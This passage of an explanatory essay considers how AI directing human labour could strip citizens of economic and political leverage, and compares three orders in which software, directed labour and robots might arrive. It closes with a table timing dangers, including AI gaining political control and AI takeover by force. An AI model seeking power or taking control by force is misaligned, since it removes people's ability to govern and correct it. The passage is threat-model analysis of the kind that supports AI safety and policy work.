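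Citizens could lose their political power along with their work. Binder argues that governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers with oil wells need them less and often ignore them. He writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), arguing that governments and companies will have less reason to invest in people once AI provides their wealth.

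People could lose influence to AI without a coup or secret plot. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people to take part. As AI replaces people in each of them, that dependence weakens, and the changes can reinforce one another. For instance, a government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies has more reason to pass laws that suit those companies.

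If AI directed human labour, citizens might lose their leverage in two steps. Office workers would lose theirs first, while builders, miners and electricians would keep theirs until robots arrived. A government that needed ten million construction workers would have to keep them healthy and reasonably willing, but it would have less reason to educate them because AI would do the thinking. People could still refuse to work, but they would already have lost much of their influence over its purpose.

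The years of directed labour might be the last good opportunity for workers to exchange their bargaining power for something more durable, such as a share in the robot factories or a constitutional right to income. The workers in *AI 2027* receive company shares, but these cannot save them, because ownership depends on courts and governments, which by then do what the AI recommends. The same bargain would be worth much more if people made it before AI had political control.

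### Three orders of events

The dangers could arrive in at least three orders:

- Software first. AI becomes superintelligent, then directs people, and robots come last, as in *AI 2027*.
- Directed labour first. AI learns to run physical work and spreads through the economy before it becomes superintelligent, because software progress stalls or governments hold it back.
- Robots at the same time. Good robots are ready when the AI is, so there is little or no teleoperated-human phase.

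Forethought thinks people may be able to influence the order. It thinks an intelligence explosion would be unusually dangerous if it came suddenly in an otherwise unchanged world, and suggests speeding up other uses of AI that would leave society better prepared. AI-directed labour is a doubtful candidate for this. It could make countries richer and give them practice at managing AI agents, but it would also give AI a large role in the physical economy. Forethought warns that rapid economic change could just as easily produce a growing unemployed class, with small elites making decisions in secret.

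An international agreement could also change the order. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. The ten extra years would give directed labour, and probably robots, time to spread first. People would then face unemployment and lose their leverage while human governments were still in charge.

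The table's entries are inferences from these arguments about when each danger would become serious. None of the dangers is certain to happen.

| Danger | Software first | Directed labour first | Robots at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of office jobs | Early, with manual work available for a short time | Early, with manual work available for longer | Early, with manual jobs disappearing soon afterwards |
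| Arms race | During the phase, with superintelligent AI advising both sides | During the phase, with people still in charge | At once, and an early lead could last |
| Companies or rulers seizing power | Before the phase through politics, after it by force | Gradually, through control of the AI that guides workers | Quickly, since they need neither workers nor soldiers |
| AI gaining political control | Before the phase | Probably after the phase begins, as governments come to rely on AI | Around the time robots arrive |
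| AI takeover by force | During the phase | During the phase, perhaps by an AI that is not yet superintelligent | Once AI controls enough robots |
| Citizens losing their leverage | By the end of the phase, or earlier if AI already governs | At the end of the phase | Within a few years |
| AI able to survive human extinction | After the phase, or earlier through new technology | After the phase, possibly many years later | Soonest of the three |
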